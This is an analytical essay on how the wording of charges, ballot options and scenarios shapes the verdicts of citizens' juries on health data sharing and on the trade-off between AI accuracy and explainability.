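These people had heard the arguments before. The candidates had discussed the issue in the presidential debates, and one rhyming slogan against gay couples came up in four separate groups. In *Deliberation and Framing*, Leeper and Slothuus (2018) argue that competition between political parties can give citizens rival frames, and with them many of the benefits of deliberation, even if they never take part in a formal discussion. If so, people who meet to discuss a well-known controversy are already protected against a one-sided introduction. Few people come with ready arguments about record linkage. Half of the York jurors were unsure about the sepsis software at the start, and on a subject like that jurors may have fewer rival frames to set against the organisers'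 description.

The result may not apply to juries, for two further reasons. Marriage and civil union differ in legal and religious standing, so a group that treated them differently may have been responding to a real difference. Counts of what people said also don't show what they would have decided.

### How the organisers' frame gets in

In both sets of experiments, the frame is a short text that people read or hear once. Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, argues that a mini-public's frame enters at several stages. The sponsor, the venue and the choice of speakers suggest what kind of problem the participants face. The briefing then frames the problem further through its title, opening sentences, selection of facts, list of policies and arguments on each side. The result can be slanted even if nobody intends it and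 every page looks balanced.

Barisione's example is Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels in 2007. Participants discussed pensions, among other subjects, and opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66% to 42%. The briefing opened by explaining that Europeans were living longer and having fewer children, which would leave fewer workers to pay for pensioners. The only two facts it listed were about population. It set out four approaches with arguments for and against, but he found that only the last four of the 18 arguments dealt with fairness, physically demanding work or the risk that people would lose their savings. The organisers had consulted members of four of the eight political groups in the European Parliament about the arguments.

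Barisione distinguishes a counterargument from a counterframe. Replying that a later retirement age would save too little money is a counterargument, because it still treats pensions as a question of cost. Someone who asks whether it is fair to keep a bricklayer working until 70 introduces a counterframe. Arguments for and against can be balanced on cost without raising the question of fairness.

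Barisione's reading of the briefing is convincing, but he doesn't claim to have measured its effect. What participants learned could explain the fall in opposition just as well. The share of correct answers to nine factual questions rose from 39% to 55%, and anyone who had just learned how few workers would be supporting each pensioner had a good reason to reconsider. The pension question also showed the largest change among dozens of opinion questions, so it isn't typical of the event. Barisione calls for experiments to separate the effects of the argument from those of the frame. One such experiment could give a second group of participants the same population figures in a booklet that began with working conditions.

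Barisione cites Mirenowicz's work on a French citizens' conference about genetically modified crops. The conference tended to focus on national competition. Nine conferences on the same subject in other countries did not lead citizens to choose between options such as sustainable agriculture and local food security. Inviting equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the crops would not have added those options.

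### Bringing rival frames into the room

The political theorists Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren accept that people need frames to make sense of a political issue. In their 2014 chapter *Deliberative Democracy and Framing Effects*, they argued that well-designed mini-publics might overcome these effects. Organisers would set out several ways of seeing the issue and help participants compare them, so that no single frame goes unnoticed.

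Barisione similarly recommends that organisers ask parties, unions, academics and civil society groups how each would describe the problem, identify the few basic frames behind their answers, and involve people who hold each frame in writing the briefing. He would also bring in "reframers", independent analysts who ask participants early on how else they might think about the subject. In a health data jury, a reframer might ask why the charge concerns patients' control over their records rather than who should own the database, or whether the NHS would do more good by spending the money on nurses.

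Blue and Dale (2016), in *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change*, draw on two climate panels in Alberta that they worked on. One panel treated climate change as a matter of energy and cutting emissions, and the other as a matter of water and adapting to change. Both frames are reasonable, but they make different recommendations seem natural. The panels also differed in their sponsors and in whether they fed into an existing policy decision, so comparing their conclusions can't isolate the effect of the frame. Blue and Dale argue that a range of frames has to be available from the start, because helping quieter people to speak is not enough if everyone has only the sponsor's description to work with.

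They also point out that two opposing frames can still be too narrow. The dispute between people who accept climate science and people who deny it takes up much of the media's attention, leaving less for questions about food, water and the economic system. A health data jury that hears one witness for sharing and one for privacy could have the same problem, because both witnesses would be answering the same question, however sharply they disagreed.

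Research on issue guides, the booklets that introduce a subject to a discussion group, addresses a similar concern. Public Agenda's *Beyond Debate* describes a test of whether guides that set out a range of approaches lead to more civil and productive conversations than guides written as a two-sided debate. Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012) compared groups of students to see how exposure to frameworks like those of the National Issues Forums, an American programme of public discussions, affected the conversations they later promoted. Both projects are about the quality of discussion, and a better guide could make a group more courteous and curious without reducing the effect of the sponsor's wording on its verdict.

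Adding frames doesn't remove the organisers' influence either, because they have to choose which frames to add. Barisione observes that the four pension approaches in Tomorrow's Europe gained equal legitimacy just by appearing side by side in equal space. A list of frames would have the same effect. An organiser who gave climate denial as much space as climate science would be adding a frame, but would also be misleading the participants.

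### One charge and one information pack

Neither prediction fully fits a health data jury. All the jurors get the same charge and the same briefing, as in Druckman and Nelson's same-article groups, where the framing effect persisted. But they also hear witnesses who argue for opposing sides, they have days to think, and the charge may mention both benefits and risks, as the first Manchester jury's did.

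A jury most likely corrects the parts of a framing that its witnesses or members dispute and keeps the parts they all take for granted. If a charge stressed the medical benefits, the campaigner for patient control would still bring up data leaks, and the wording would probably matter little by the time of the vote. But if everyone involved assumed that the choice was between research and privacy, the witnesses for each side would have little reason to raise a third consideration. This is an inference from small groups and short conversations, and nobody has tested it on a jury.

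Jurors can fill some of the gaps themselves, like the Manchester juror who suspected a plan to close emergency departments. A jury is more likely than a small discussion group to include someone who thinks of such an objection. If one person in ten would think of it, a random jury of 18 has an 85% chance of including at least one such person, while a group of five has a 41% chance. If only one in a hundred would, the jury's chance is 17%. That person then has to speak up and persuade the others that the point is relevant.

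Discussion can free jurors from the wording of a briefing more easily than from the list of options. A juror can challenge a sentence in the briefing on the first day and forget it by the third, but every juror has to return to the options to vote. If the final questionnaire had left no space for other answers, the three Manchester jurors who wrote in their own would have had to pick an option they didn't want or leave the question blank, and the totals would have understated how much the jurors' opinions varied.

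No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned different charges to real mini-publics, on health data or any other topic. Recent research has concentrated on other parts of the design. *How Deliberation Happens* compares 19 forums and finds that improvements in participants' reasoning depended on how the organisers designed the event, especially on whether they spent time building the group. The comparison did not test framing, but group building could plausibly protect against a slanted charge, because jurors who have learned to question one another's reasons might also question the organisers' description of the problem.

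Small groups would make a first test feasible. With five people in each group and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, compared with 2.7 for juries of 18. Detecting a shift from 40% to 60% would then take about 27 groups for each wording, or 270 people in all, not many more than in the civil unions experiment. Researchers could show each group a short version of the evidence from a real jury. To learn whether opposing witnesses cancel the effect of a slanted charge, they would have to test both wordings with and without the witnesses. That would take 108 groups and 540 people, as many people as 30 full juries, but each person would take part for an afternoon instead of three or four days.

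## What health data juries were asked and what they answered

Several teams have asked different health data juries different questions. Without an experiment, readers can at least compare the verdicts.

The charges vary most in how much they assume before the jury meets. The Scottish charge on newborn blood spots, in *Feasibility and ethics of using data from the Scottish newborn blood spot*, left room for refusal by asking about the public interest before asking about conditions. Braunack-Mayer, Green and colleagues, in *Placing conditions on sharing general practice data for research*, also left room for refusal when they asked two Australian juries in 2023 "under what conditions, if any" researchers should use family doctors' records. In 2020, Street, Fabrianesi and colleagues (2021), in *Sharing administrative health data with private industry*, asked "Under what circumstances is it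 permissible" for governments to share health data with companies for research and development. This wording assumes that such circumstances exist, so a juror who disagrees has to challenge the question itself.

Other charges take a scheme as given. Kapadi, Turner-Uaandja and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy*, asked for the "most appropriate way for patients to consent" to one study's use of their anonymised data. The three pandemic juries that NIHR ARC Greater Manchester commissioned in 2021 judged schemes that were already running. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, assumed even more in 2019 and 2020, when it asked three juries what makes "a fair partnership" between the NHS and researchers, charities and industry, as Connected by Data's *Citizens' Jury* records. Jurors could define fairness, but the question assumed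 that there would be a partnership.

The table also covers the first group in NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025) and the jury in *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (Ford, Oswald and colleagues, 2020). That jury considered an invented patient called Tom.

| Jury | Charge, in brief | What it takes for granted | Options offered | Jurors | Verdict |
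|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 2017 | Is research access to blood spots in the public interest and, if so, on what conditions? | Public interest is the right test | Open | 18 | Yes, on four conditions, including an opt-out |
| Brighton, published 2020 | Should a health centre and a mental health trust release coded data and free text? | The user is a university | Yes, opt-out, opt-in, no, other | 18 | Opt-out for free text; an even split between yes and opt-out for coded data |
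| Parramatta, 2020 | In what circumstances may governments share health data with industry? | Such circumstances exist | Open, with guiding questions | 19 | Yes, with conditions; no recommendation on consent |
| Wollongong, 2020 | The same | The same | The same | 20 | Yes, with conditions; 13 for waiving consent, 7 for an opt-out |
| Three English juries, 2021 | Do you support three pandemic schemes, what should happen to them, and who should decide? | The schemes exist | Set questions on each scheme | 53 | Support for all three, with independent review |
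| Greater Manchester, 2022 | How should lung cancer patients consent to a study's use of their data? | The study will use the data | Four consent models, each rated separately | 24 | Opt-out, with full information |
| Sydney, 2023 | On what conditions, if any, should researchers use family doctors' records? | Very little | Open, with guiding questions | 19 | Yes, with 24 recommendations, including an opt-out |
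| Melbourne, 2023 | The same | The same | The same | 20 | Yes, with 19 recommendations, including an opt-out |
| NHS England, first group, 2024 | What must the health and care system do for you to feel confident about its use of data? | The system uses the data | Discussion, with set options on some topics | 120 | No single verdict; support with safeguards |

The table can't show that any charge produced its verdict, because the juries differed in other ways too. Australia and the UK have different privacy laws. The Melbourne jury met after the city had been through a very long Covid lockdown, which Braunack-Mayer and colleagues suggest may have affected jurors' trust in government. The lung cancer jury was made up of patients, carers and people with an interest in research, while the Australian jurors came from commercial panels of study volunteers. The juries also heard different witnesses,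 sat for different lengths of time and considered different records. Organisers choose a charge to suit the policy dispute at hand, so the wording and the topic usually change together.

Juries given the same charge can still differ on some points. Juries in Parramatta and Wollongong, two cities near Sydney, followed the same programme a short time apart, and Street and colleagues describe their recommendations as very similar. Yet the first jury thought individual consent unworkable, while the second discussed it at length and split 13 to 7. A difference of that size between juries with different charges could easily have causes other than the wording.

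### How a question about conditions produces a yes

Every jury in the table accepted some form of data sharing, nearly always with conditions. The form of the questions may partly explain this.

Some jurors will accept a scheme as it stands, some will accept it only with safeguards, and some will refuse it whatever the safeguards. If jurors are asked under what conditions the scheme should go ahead, the first two groups both count as supporters. If they are asked whether it should go ahead at all, those who want safeguards have to guess which ones will apply, and those who expect weak ones will vote no.

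Ford and colleagues asked jurors whether a health centre should give a university the written notes of patients with diabetes. Four said yes, 12 said yes only if patients could opt out, two said yes only if patients opted in, and nobody said no. On a plain yes-or-no ballot, the first four would presumably have voted yes and the other 14 could have voted either way, so the same opinions could have produced anywhere from four to 18 votes in favour. In the second Manchester jury on linked records, refusals fell from four to one when the ballot also offered opt-out and opt-in options.

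When a jury is asked about conditions, a juror who dislikes the scheme can also have most effect by helping to write strict ones, and will then appear in the report as a supporter. One 20-year-old in Parramatta refused to do this, arguing that governments shouldn't share the data because the necessary level of security did not exist. Another juror with the same doubt could have voted to share the data provided that it was secure, and would have been counted as a yes despite also being against sharing it today.

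Two figures from Australia fit this account, but they are a poor test of it. In 2020, 38 of the 39 jurors supported in principle the sharing of administrative health data, such as hospital and insurance records, with private industry. In a questionnaire after the 2023 juries, only 18 of 39 jurors agreed that researchers in private industry should have family doctors' records. People may well be more protective of those records, and the questionnaire listed companies alongside universities and government departments, which could make companies look worse by comparison. The figure of 38 also seems to rest on what the researchers heard in discussion, since neither jury's list of recommendations includes a vote on the principle.

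Adding "if any" to the charge made little visible difference. Both of the 2023 juries backed research use of family doctors' records, as did almost 95% of the jurors who replied to an anonymous evaluation. A charge that presupposes a yes probably doesn't create much support for research in general, because most people who learn about it are in favour anyway. Such a charge could matter much more for a use that divides people, such as access by companies.

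Ford and colleagues raise a second difficulty about their own work. They had asked jurors for "suggestions" to ease their concerns, not for "conditions" of sharing, so they couldn't tell whether the jury's support depended on anyone following the suggestions. Calling them conditions only partly solves the problem, because a minister given 24 recommendations still wouldn't know what to do if the government could follow only 20. Organisers could ask jurors, for each condition, whether they would still support the scheme without it.

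The Scottish charge comes closer because it required a decision as well as conditions. But the jury gave both in a single verdict for conditional access, so it is unclear how it would have voted on access alone. The questionnaires give a better idea of how strong the support was. After the first day, ten of the 19 jurors had no concerns about research use and nine had minor ones. After the second day, when more critical witnesses had spoken, eight of the remaining 18 had no concerns, nine had minor ones and one had major ones.

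### Consent depends on the records and on the menu

Opt-in didn't come first in any of these juries. They differed far more on whether patients need an individual choice at all.

The best evidence that the type of record matters comes from the Brighton jury, where the same 18 people answered three versions of one question. The first version was about coded data, which is the diagnoses, prescriptions and test results that doctors enter from a fixed list. Eight jurors would release this data without giving patients a choice, eight wanted an opt-out and two wanted an opt-in. The second was about free text, such as doctors' notes and letters, and four of the eight who had asked for no choice apparently moved to the opt-out. Four jurors explained why their answers differed, and two of them said that free text was more sensitive. If the four who moved had changed their answers at random, they would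 all have moved in the same direction one time in eight, so this evidence is only suggestive. The change is sensible, though, because free text carries a higher risk of identifying someone.

The third version replaced Tom's diabetes with mental health records from patients who heard voices. Nobody changed their answer. Jurors may have thought the illness made no difference, or they may have wanted to look consistent because both questions were on one form.

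The Australian juries seem to have been more permissive about use by companies than about research in general, the reverse of what might be expected. When the users were companies, 13 of the 20 Wollongong jurors were prepared to waive consent. Asked about research in general, the Sydney jury voted unanimously for an opt-out, as did 18 of the 20 Melbourne jurors, with the other two unsure. Braunack-Mayer and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of record, because family doctors know their patients for years and write down things about their work and private lives that a hospital might not. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the Brighton result, but neither Australian project tested it by asking one jury about both kinds of record.

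The wording of the two Wollongong options may also have affected the vote. One said only that people should be able to opt out of having their data shared. The other would waive consent "subject to approval by the independent panel", which the jury had just designed to vet every application, so only the waiver was paired with a safeguard. A juror could reasonably have wanted both the panel and an opt-out, and the 7 to 13 split doesn't show how many did.

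The Parramatta jurors did not vote on consent. They thought that nobody could practically obtain it from so many people, and that refusals would leave the data unrepresentative. When the facilitator asked whether everyone agreed that neither opt-in nor opt-out would work, the jurors answered yes. None of the eight questions that the researchers set for small groups that day was about consent. None of the seven guiding questions in 2023 was about which consent model to use either, although one was about how patients should learn about the use of their records. Both of the 2023 juries still put consent first in their recommendations, which suggests that it mattered to them without much prompting.

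The lung cancer jury mainly considered consent, and jurors' opinions changed a lot over two days. They rated four consent models separately at three points. One was "fully informed" opt-in, which relied on long information sheets and written forms, and another was a simpler version of opt-in.

| Consent model | Agreed at the start | Agreed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed opt-in | 67% | 46% |
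| Simplified opt-in | 83% | 42% |
| Opt-out | not stated, but below simplified opt-in | 79% |
| No additional consent | 50% | 50% |

The final figures add up to 217%, so jurors on average thought that just over two of the four models were appropriate. A ballot with one vote each might have produced a similar winner, but with quite different percentages, and it would not have shown that half the jury accepted no additional consent, which was what the law allowed. Kapadi and colleagues explain that the researchers would see only anonymised data, so the law did not require them to ask for consent. The jurors knew that the risk was low and still wanted patients to have information and a choice.

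The jurors wanted patients to get so much information that their opt-out model begins to resemble an opt-in. Every juror agreed that a health professional should explain the study in person and that patients should get an information sheet. Kapadi and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to simplified opt-in. The main difference is that if a patient has the conversation and says nothing, the study includes her data under the jury's model but not under simplified opt-in. Support for simplified opt-in had halved by then, although the two models would feel much the same to most patients.

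Under the Scottish jury's opt-out, parents could withdraw a baby's blood spot within a year of the birth, and the child could decide again at 16. A juror in Manchester had also raised the idea of a new choice at 16 the year before, when the jury was asked about different records. Small agreements like this are perhaps more telling than the general popularity of opt-out, which has an advantage in the UK because it is familiar. NHS England already runs a national opt-out for uses of confidential patient information beyond a person's own care.

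### How far companies may go

The Parramatta and Wollongong juries received the same charge about industry but reached different views. Parramatta's jury listed drug companies and device manufacturers alongside universities and government departments as bodies that should have access. Its jurors thought any organisation could earn or lose trust, and several had no more faith in government than in business. Wollongong's jury trusted government more and wanted only government agencies to handle raw data. Companies would have to satisfy the independent panel before they got any data.

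Both juries had an easier question to answer than the phrase "private industry" suggests. Street and colleagues defined it as companies that develop, make and sell medicines and medical devices, and explicitly excluded health insurers and marketing firms. The English juries of 2016 had refused insurers and a health club chain most firmly. Excluding those users makes the near-unanimous support in principle less surprising. One Parramatta juror wanted to include insurers and marketing companies, but the jury didn't take this up.

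Other juries were not asked about commercial use. The Brighton jury considered only university research, so we can't infer from its favourable verdict on free text whether it would have let a software company use the same notes. The Scottish jurors raised commercial access themselves and worried about it more on the second day. Members of the lung cancer jury approved of using data for direct patient benefit and thought commercial research did not meet that standard, but they were not asked to vote on commercial research.

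Most of these juries disliked the idea of companies using health data just to make money, and their refusal of such uses seems to hold whatever question a jury is given. The one direct vote on it is hard to interpret. Sydney's recommendations include a rule against providing data where private profit is likely to be the only benefit. The published count is one juror in favour, 13 unsure and five against, which would make the rule by far the least popular item on the list and an odd one to recommend. The article's text, however, treats it as the jury's settled view. The first two numbers may have been swapped by mistake, in which case 13 jurors were in favour, one was unsure and five were against. Even on that more natural reading, almost a third of the jury didn't support the rule. One juror pointed out that it is hard to say when something is purely for profit, since a company that finds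 a better way to get medicine to patients helps them and also makes more money.

Learning about research made the 2023 jurors more willing to share family doctors' records with both university and private-industry researchers, but support for university researchers grew more. In surveys before and after the juries, the number of jurors who would share records with university researchers rose from 12 to 35 of 39. For industry researchers it rose from five to 18, so the gap grew from seven jurors to 17. Someone could truthfully report either that support for company access more than tripled or that most informed jurors still didn't support it.

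### What recurs under most charges

Almost all the juries demanded public benefit. The Scottish jury's first condition was that research should aim to advance medicine in ways that could benefit public health. The Sydney jury would provide records only for research related to improving health outcomes, and the Melbourne jury only to advance medical practice and benefit the public. The juries agree partly because "public benefit" is a loose term. A drug company and a patients' group could both accept it and still disagree about which applications meet it. When the Wollongong jury voted on whether to release individual-level data only for purposes that contribute to the "public good", 13 jurors said yes, one said no and six were undecided. Street and colleagues add that jurors used the term in its everyday sense, to mean a widely available benefit.

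The juries also favoured independent oversight, and were more specific about it. Both 2020 juries wanted a new body to vet applications and check on companies afterwards. The Sydney jury asked for a governance body that included consumers and community leaders, and the Scottish jury for an independent regulator that could punish misuse. Only 6% of the pandemic jurors wanted the responsible minister or organisation to decide what happened to the schemes, while most preferred review by an independent group of experts and lay people. This agreement is worth taking seriously because the juries considered very different subjects, and one was looking back at an emergency.

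Some of the agreement came from the programme, however. The eight questions for small groups in 2020 covered access, protection, oversight, purpose, penalties, costs, public information and the release of results. The published recommendations fall under the same eight headings, with Wollongong's views on consent added to the first. Few people would answer no to "Should particular penalties be applied if companies break the rules?", and both juries recommended penalties without a dissenting vote. A jury that had chosen its own headings might have wanted penalties just as much, but it might also have spent the time on other topics. The Braunack-Mayer team asked seven similar questions in 2023, so the resemblance between the two projects is less impressive than it would be if the questions had come from different researchers.

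Jurors also asked for openness under nearly every charge, but they meant different things by it. In Scotland they proposed a website where anyone could see what researchers were doing with the blood spots and what they had found. In Brighton they wanted patients to know from the start who would use their notes and why. Jurors disagreed more about openness when companies would use the data. The Parramatta jury voted 14 to one, with four undecided, to tell the public which companies had which data. It then decided, with one dissenter, that companies needn't publish their results if this would hurt their commercial interests, as long as they reported them to the oversight body. The Wollongong jury drafted two contradictory recommendations on public information before agreeing to leave the matter to its panel.

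In the pandemic juries, support for a scheme was linked to how open jurors thought it was. They rated OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing family doctors' records securely, as the most transparent, trustworthy and secure of the three schemes. 77% of jurors were very much in favour of the decision to introduce it, compared with 38% for the NHS COVID-19 Data Store and Platform, which brought together data from many sources. Support for continuing the schemes for as long as they were useful ranged from 58% for the data store to 87% for OpenSAFELY. Because there were only three schemes, and they also differed in purpose and security, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap was due to transparency.

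The government had presented the extra data sharing as necessary for the common good in a crisis. Laverty, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *The power and promise of transparency*, studied the jurors' small-group discussions and found that jurors saw this utilitarian justification as a problem. It left people little room to voice concerns and made some of them cynical. The jurors supported the schemes anyway, so a count of votes would not show that they evidently resented the government's framing.

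### NHS England changes the topic

NHS England's programme is much larger than any of the juries. It planned three groups and later extended this to four, running from 2024 to 2026. The first dealt with principles of access, and the others with the single patient record and family doctors' data, with opt-outs, and with linking health records to data from outside health. Each group was meant to have 120 people and to be held in different locations. If opinion on consent differs between groups, the reason may be the change of topic or the change of participants.

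The first group met for 15 hours over three days in May 2024, in Sheffield, Plymouth, Canterbury and north London. Ninety of the members were chosen by lottery, and recruiters found the other 30 to fill gaps, partly by looking for people who were wary of sharing data. Another 88 people from groups that such events often miss, including homeless people and survivors of domestic abuse, took part in smaller workshops and interviews.

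The central question, about what the system must do for people to feel confident, works much like "under what conditions?" because it calls for a list of reassurances. But the group was also asked how likely they were to opt out of having their data shared, which allowed a flat refusal. At the start, 33% said "very unlikely", and at the end 73% did. Only 83 people answered at the end, compared with 97 at the start, so some of the rise could reflect who filled in the second form. But that 73% is about half of the original 120 people, and the rise is too big for missing forms to explain all of it. The number who were very likely to opt out went from four to eight, which could be chance or could mean that a few people heard something they didn't like.

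Views on consent shifted with the topic as this one group worked through ten case studies. Participants wanted the NHS app to ask for explicit permission before using someone's location to send pollen alerts. For research on infections in care homes, they wanted a clear, easy-to-use opt-out, and some worried about residents who couldn't understand the choice. For breast scans, some people wanted to be asked for consent because the images felt intimate, though others understood that the study didn't involve individual consent. NHS England gives no votes on these cases, so we can't tell how many people changed their answer from one to the next.

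Four of the case studies came in two versions, shown one after the other, which is the closest the programme came to testing framing. People were much less comfortable when the developer of a breast cancer diagnosis tool was a start-up drug company instead of a medical charity. They trusted a British firm more than a Canadian one, and a research paper more than a new drug. Whether a disease was common or rare made little difference to their trust.

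These comparisons are useful because the same people considered both versions, but some changed more than one thing at once. The drug company was also a start-up, and participants doubted whether a start-up could keep data secure, which is a separate concern from its interest in profit. In the other example, a British "academic pharmaceutical company" became a Canadian start-up, so both the nationality and the type of firm changed. Everyone also saw the two versions in the same order and knew what had changed, which encourages people to find a difference. Giving half of the tables the second version first would have helped.

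The options offered affected the discussion of who should approve research. Earlier local consultations had suggested that people wanted their own region's committee to decide on access to its data. NHS England's group chose between three procedures for a researcher who needed data from three regions: one application to one committee, one application to three committees, or three separate applications. Almost everyone rejected the last as slow and bureaucratic, and the group divided about evenly between central coordination and a say for every region. Local control lost some of its appeal once participants saw that it could mean delay and bureaucracy. The example made these problems look small, though, and participants didn't consider a study that needed ten committees.

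Organisers also deliberately left out the option of charging different users different prices when the group discussed how the NHS should get value from its data, because policy officials had advised against including it. NHS England acknowledges this and explains that assumptions about which policies were realistic limited the discussion. Both of the 2020 juries in Australia had recommended that companies pay for access, so an English group might well have had views on who should pay how much.

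Informed people may become more cautious about linking health records with other government data. In the 2023 Australian surveys, jurors' willingness to share rose for every organisation and purpose connected with health. But the number willing to allow links to education records fell from 24 to 20 of the 39 jurors, to social services records from 26 to 23, and to criminal justice records from 18 to 15. Changes of three or four people are weak evidence on their own, but all three numbers fell while nearly all the others rose. A general question about "data sharing" would not have shown this difference.

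## How the choice of scenario changes verdicts on AI

NHS England's group took a different view of consent from one case study to the next, but NHS England published no votes. Two juries on artificial intelligence allow a more exact comparison, because the same people voted on one question in four scenarios. In February 2019, 18 people in Coventry and 18 in Manchester each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even when this makes the systems less accurate.

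### Three systems and four decisions

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) commissioned the juries with a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester while preparing guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions. Most jurors (32 of 36) came through a job website, and quotas matched the census. The organisers also tried to match the jurors' views to a national survey in which 64% of people were uncomfortable with leaving more decisions entirely to machines, and 23 of the 36 jurors (64%) felt the same way.

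On the first two days the jurors learned about AI and the law, then heard one witness argue for accuracy and another for explanation. They considered the four decisions on the third and fourth days. For each decision, according to the Jefferson Center, which ran the juries and helped design them, jurors read a description, watched a recorded interview with someone from the field, and questioned a computer scientist about how AI would work there. They discussed the systems in small groups before voting privately.

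The choice was always between the same three systems.

| System | How it works | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Expert system, which follows set rules | 75%, below a human expert | Full: people can trace the reasoning from start to end |
| B | Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 85%, level with a human expert | Partial: people know which factors mattered, but not how |
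| C | Deep learning, which finds complex patterns in data | 95%, better than a human expert | None |

The two health decisions were diagnosing a stroke and matching donated kidneys to patients. The other two were shortlisting job applicants for a private company and deciding which offenders the police should send to a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting them. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports the combined votes.

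| Decision | System A | System B | System C | Explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

*Jurors out of 36, with the decisions in the order the juries considered them.*

At least 25 jurors must have chosen system C for kidneys and a different system for criminal justice, and at most three can have done the reverse. Even if 28 moved away from C and three moved towards it, random and independent changes of mind would produce such a one-sided result less than one time in 200,000. Fatigue or growing familiarity with AI can't easily explain the pattern either, because the organisers alternated health and non-health decisions, and support for C fell, rose and fell again.

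### Good reasons for different answers

A juror who cares equally about patients and job applicants could still choose different systems for them. Suppose a wrong decision does harm h, and a partial explanation is worth v to each person who receives one. Over 100 decisions, system C makes ten fewer mistakes than system B, which avoids harm of 10h, but people lose explanations worth 100v. The juror should therefore choose C if v is less than a tenth of h.

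A missed stroke can kill, so a mistake can do great harm. Jurors also saw little value in an explanation, because a patient in an emergency needs treatment first and can't change the facts behind the diagnosis. In recruitment, they saw less harm in a mistake, since they doubted that there was one best person for a job, and more value in an explanation, since a rejected applicant could use it to do better next time. Jurors whose votes differed for these reasons were responding appropriately to differences between the scenarios.

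Jurors didn't always favour accuracy when the stakes were high. In the criminal justice scenario, a wrong decision could leave someone who should have had help facing prosecution, yet this was where jurors most wanted an explanation. They argued that an explanation would help offenders change their behaviour and allow people to check for bias. They talked much less about bias in the health scenarios, and not at all in the stroke scenario.

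Jurors also compared AI with human decision-makers. In the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), only one juror thought that an AI decision needed an explanation where a human would not normally give one. This comparison is a reasonable guide to what people expect, but it makes the verdict depend on current human practice. If doctors routinely explained how they had diagnosed a stroke, the same jurors might have wanted an AI system to do so too.

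### What else differed between the scenarios

The recorded interviews offered different perspectives in different scenarios. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. In the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems rather than be subject to them. No rejected applicant or former offender appeared. The research team acknowledges that this may have affected the votes. In a possible example, one Coventry juror cited in a written reason the evidence that most stroke patients don't ask how doctors diagnosed them.

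The organisations using the systems also differed. The NHS would run both health systems, while a private company and a police force would run the other two. In a survey commissioned by the RSA, a British charity, 60% of people already opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice. Some jurors may therefore have voted for systems A and B out of distrust of employers or the police, or of automation itself.

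Jurors may also have disbelieved some of the accuracy figures. System C was 95% accurate in every scenario, but a later scan can confirm a stroke, whereas nobody can easily check whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job. One Manchester juror doubted that AI could predict "something as abstract as potential to reoffend". A Coventry juror thought accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective. If these jurors treated 95% as 80%, they were judging a less accurate system than the one described.

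All three choices were AI systems, so a juror who wanted a police officer to decide had to pick the nearest substitute. In Manchester, a discussion group favoured system A because its members expected more contact with officers, who would take "feelings and remorse" into account. That reason concerns neither accuracy nor explanation. Some of the 15 votes for A in criminal justice may have been votes for human involvement, although the published figures don't show how many.

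With only two scenarios of each kind, it is also hard to tell which shared features of the health decisions affected the verdicts. The ICO lists several possibilities, including urgency, the scope for bias, the type of data and whether the person affected can change the outcome. The research team recommends that policymakers set different rules for different sectors, but these features can vary within a sector. An AI system that predicts diabetes from a patient's diet and exercise is medical, yet an explanation could help the patient as much as it would help a job applicant. A further jury could compare two versions of the kidney scenario, one in which patients can improve their chances of a match and one in which they can't.

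### A randomised version of the choice

Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, put a similar choice to 468 people online in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four decisions: diagnosing an eye disease, hiring, credit scoring or selecting offenders for rehabilitation. Each person then chose a system on behalf of an organisation. The three systems had the same accuracy figures as in the juries.

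People again preferred accuracy more often in medicine. The published coefficients imply that about 43% chose the most accurate system for the eye disease, compared with 31% for offenders and 29% for hiring or credit. These people heard no witnesses and had no discussion, but their preferences differed in the same direction as the juries'. The gap was only 12 to 14 percentage points, compared with more than 60 in the juries.

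The larger gap in the juries could have several causes. A stroke is more urgent than a slowly developing eye disease, and the experiment's participants spent about seven minutes on the task, compared with the jurors' five days. Jurors also considered all four decisions, which encouraged them to look for contrasts, just as NHS England's participants could compare two versions of a case study. The evidence and discussion may have helped jurors notice real differences between the decisions, or the interviews may have exaggerated those differences. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that officials should trust the direction of the juries' result more than its size.

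Hunsicker and colleagues also tested equivalence framing. Half of the participants read how often a system was right (for example, in 95% of cases), and the other half read how often it was wrong (in 5%). The researchers expected people who saw error rates to choose accuracy more often, but found no significant effect. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 0.81 times as high with the accuracy wording as with the error wording (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.14), so a moderate effect is still possible. The accuracy wording did make people trust their chosen system slightly more, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

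This only partly answers the ICO's worry that the wording of the scenarios and questions in its own juries might have led jurors to think about the majority who receive a correct decision. When the ICO presented the results to people from industry, some asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being the patient with the wrong diagnosis. The experiment didn't test this kind of emphasis framing, because reading that 5% of diagnoses are wrong is different from imagining that yours is one of them.

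### Where Coventry and Manchester disagreed

The two juries had the same programme, witnesses and facilitators, and their votes were similar in three of the four scenarios. The combined totals show that system C won a majority in both cities for each health decision. Even if all five votes for system B in the stroke scenario had come from one jury, 13 of its 18 members would have chosen C.

Recruitment was the exception, with Manchester's jurors splitting equally, six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose B. Subtracting Manchester's votes from the totals leaves one Coventry vote for A and three for C. An exact test on all three options gives a p value of 0.02. Because a difference could have appeared in any of four scenarios, the usual correction multiplies this by four, to 0.08. The jurors had also talked with each other for days, so their votes were not independent,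 which weakens the evidence further.

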